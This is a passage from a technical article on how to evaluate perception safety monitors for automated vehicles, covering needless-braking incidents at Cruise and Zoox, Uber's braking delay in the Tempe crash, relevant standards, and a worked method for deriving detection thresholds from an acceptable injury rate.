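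When Dario and colleagues added the strongest level of noise to the images, the monitor of image properties reduced residual hazard to zero by rejecting every image. That may be the right decision for a badly degraded camera, but it leaves the aircraft without runway detection. The study treats each image separately and doesn't simulate the landing, so it can't show how often a run of rejections just before touchdown would force the crew to abort.

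*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) includes a random monitor in its comparison. The comparison uses road images and counts only missed cars in a critical region ahead. The proposed monitor had the lowest availability cost of the five monitors, 0.032, but its safety gain was zero. A neural network had the highest safety gain, 0.0048, with an availability cost of 0.769.

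Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for both monitors, because the model is the same. In these results, though, they add up to 0.0038 for the random monitor and 0.0057 for the neural network, so small differences between the monitors can't be trusted.

### Needless braking in traffic

Official investigations have found that needless braking can injure people. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's driverless cars after reports that they braked inappropriately hard or got stuck. The agency concluded that both problems can increase the risk of a crash.

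According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes with four injuries. It found no crashes associated with cars that had stopped inappropriately. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis and updated the software.

That is roughly one crash for every 760 reports. This ratio doesn't measure the chance that a needless brake causes a crash, because some of the braking may have been justified and the reports may not cover every event. GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) reports that the danger from a stationary car depends heavily on where it has stopped and whether its hazard lights come on automatically.

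Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem. Its vehicles braked unexpectedly, which led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) covers 258 vehicles that might brake hard when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist rapidly approaches from behind.

None of these findings lists pixels marked "unknown" as a cause. The Cruise recall, for example, mentions wrong predictions of where something would move next. The cases are good evidence of what a needless stop can do, but they don't show how often a segmentation system would cause one. They also show that a simulation without traffic behind the car leaves out an important source of harm.

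Smoke is an especially difficult case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones blocked the road. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance. Stopping for every cloud of exhaust or steam would make a car a hazard in winter traffic, but ignoring them all would sometimes lead it into a fire scene. Slowing gently from a distance seems better than either, so testers should count this response separately from emergency stops.

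### The delay in Uber's test car

False alarms can also do harm indirectly, by leading developers to weaken the vehicle's response. The NTSB reported that Uber built in a delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that its system would detect hazards that didn't exist and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. For one second, the system withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It relied on the operator to take over but gave no alert. If the danger remained after that second and braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed. If braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard only to reduce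 the severity of an unavoidable impact.

In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay that followed, and only 0.2 seconds then remained. It hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

By the time the delay began, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the delay shouldn't be called the cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a mobile phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment contributed. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference,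 which removed another safeguard.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and changed the system to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before.

The delay would not have changed any score computed from the perception system's output. Testers therefore have to include every rule that determines whether and when the vehicle brakes in response to a label, and repeat the test whenever developers change one of those rules to make the ride smoother.

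### What standards and vehicle rules ask for

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system mistakes a crate for road. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The hazard analysis behind such standards starts from events on the road. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that calculates an expected number of injuries from the three factors in this analysis (frequency, severity and the chance of preventing the harm). They trace these factors to a draft of ISO 21448 and to the older ISO 26262.

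None of these factors is measured in pixels. Deriving a limit on missed unknowns from them requires an argument about how pixel errors lead to collisions, and Ferreira and colleagues say that how perception errors affect the safety of the whole system is an unsolved problem. An FPR95 below an arbitrary threshold is therefore not evidence that a vehicle meets such a standard.

US rules were looser still when the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in late 2019. NHTSA had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems and had proposed no test of their minimum performance, so there was no federal limit on pixel errors. Its guidance listed 12 safety elements, including detecting and responding to objects. Developers could voluntarily submit self-assessments, which NHTSA did not approve or reject. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them.

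Developers can at least state precisely where their evidence applies. Salvi and colleagues use ISO 34503, a guideline for describing operating conditions, to list the weather, road types and times of day in which their detector works reliably. They exclude combinations such as clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. An approver can compare such a list with the conditions in the test images.

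### From a limit on harm to a threshold

Without a ready-made pixel limit, a team has to start from the harm it will accept and work down. A simple version of the calculation is

harm per hour = λ · *m* · *c* · *s* + φ · *r* · *t*

The first part covers unknown objects that the system misses:

- λ is the number of unknown objects that the vehicle meets in its path per hour.
- *m* is the share of them that the system fails to mark in time.
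- *c* is the chance that such a miss leads to a collision.
- *s* is the chance that the collision injures someone.

The second part covers false alarms:

- φ is the number of times per hour that the vehicle brakes hard for nothing.
- *r* is the chance that this causes a collision.
- *t* is the chance that the collision injures someone.

Lowering the threshold reduces *m* and raises φ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team accepts one collision with injuries per 100,000 hours and splits that allowance equally between missed unknown objects and needless braking. If the vehicle meets one unknown object per 1,000 hours, half of the misses lead to a collision and a tenth of those collisions injure someone, the system may miss at most 10% of the objects. If one needless brake in 1,000 causes a collision and 5% of those collisions injure someone, the vehicle may brake needlessly at most once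 every ten hours. The first limit sets the highest threshold the team can use, and the second sets the lowest. If no threshold meets both limits, the team needs a better detector, a safer response to "unknown" or a lower speed.

The limit of one needless braking every ten hours is far stricter than anything in the pixel scores. At ten frames per second, it allows one in 360,000 frames. If the car braked for every marked pixel, no threshold with a false positive rate of even 1% could meet this limit. The planning software would have to brake only under stricter conditions, such as when a marked area of a certain size stays in the lane over several frames. That rule also affects *m*, so the team has to choose it together with the threshold.

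If needless brakes occur independently, 30 hours of representative driving without one would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit of one per ten hours. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than 10% of unknown objects, it would have to find all of 29 independent objects. But if unknown objects are ten times as common as the team assumed, the limit on misses falls to 1%, and the system would have to find all of 299.

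Salvi and colleagues work through a real chain of this kind for a stopped car ahead. They assume that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, this gives 0.0022 encounters per frame. They put the rate of misses at 0.23 and assume that every one leads to a crash. Multiplying the three gives

0.0022 × 0.23 × 1 ≈ 0.0005 crashes per frame

This amounts to a crash about every two kilometres, which is far too pessimistic to be much use. Salvi and colleagues leave the user to decide what rate is acceptable.

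Much of this comes from the assumption about crashes. By the paper's own description, the vehicle crashes only after 14 missed frames in a row. The tracking software loses the object after nine, and a collision becomes unavoidable after another five. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion instead of 0.23. The true chance is somewhere between the two, depending on how strongly misses cluster. For unknown objects it may well be close to 0.23, because a network that mistakes a crate for road in one frame will probably do the same in the next.

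| Link in the chain | Data that would supply it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects met per hour (λ) | Long recordings of ordinary driving, with every unknown object logged | Benchmarks favour images that contain such objects, so they can't supply a rate |
| From missed pixels to a missed object (*m*) | Labelled video of complete approaches to many different objects | Most test sets have single images or a few frames per object |
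| From a missed object to a collision (*c*) | Replays with the vehicle's own planner, brakes and other sensors | The pedestrian simulation covered one scene and assumed instant stopping |
| From false alarms to needless braking (φ) | Logs of the complete system on ordinary roads | Image benchmarks leave out the rule that triggers braking |
| From needless braking to a collision (*r*) | A count of all needless brakes, with the traffic behind | The Cruise figures don't separate needless braking from justified braking |
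| From a collision to an injury (*s*, *t*) | Crash records by speed and type of object | "Unknown" covers both an empty carton and a concrete block |

A team can start to fill the first and fourth gaps before the vehicle drives itself. It can run the complete system while a human drives, with the brakes disconnected from the system, and log every moment when it would have braked. People then have to check the recordings for unknown objects that the system ignored, because these won't appear in its log. Until such data exist, the calculation should use a range for each value. If the permitted threshold changes greatly within a plausible range for λ, more labelled images won't settle the choice, and the team should instead measure how often unknown objects appear.
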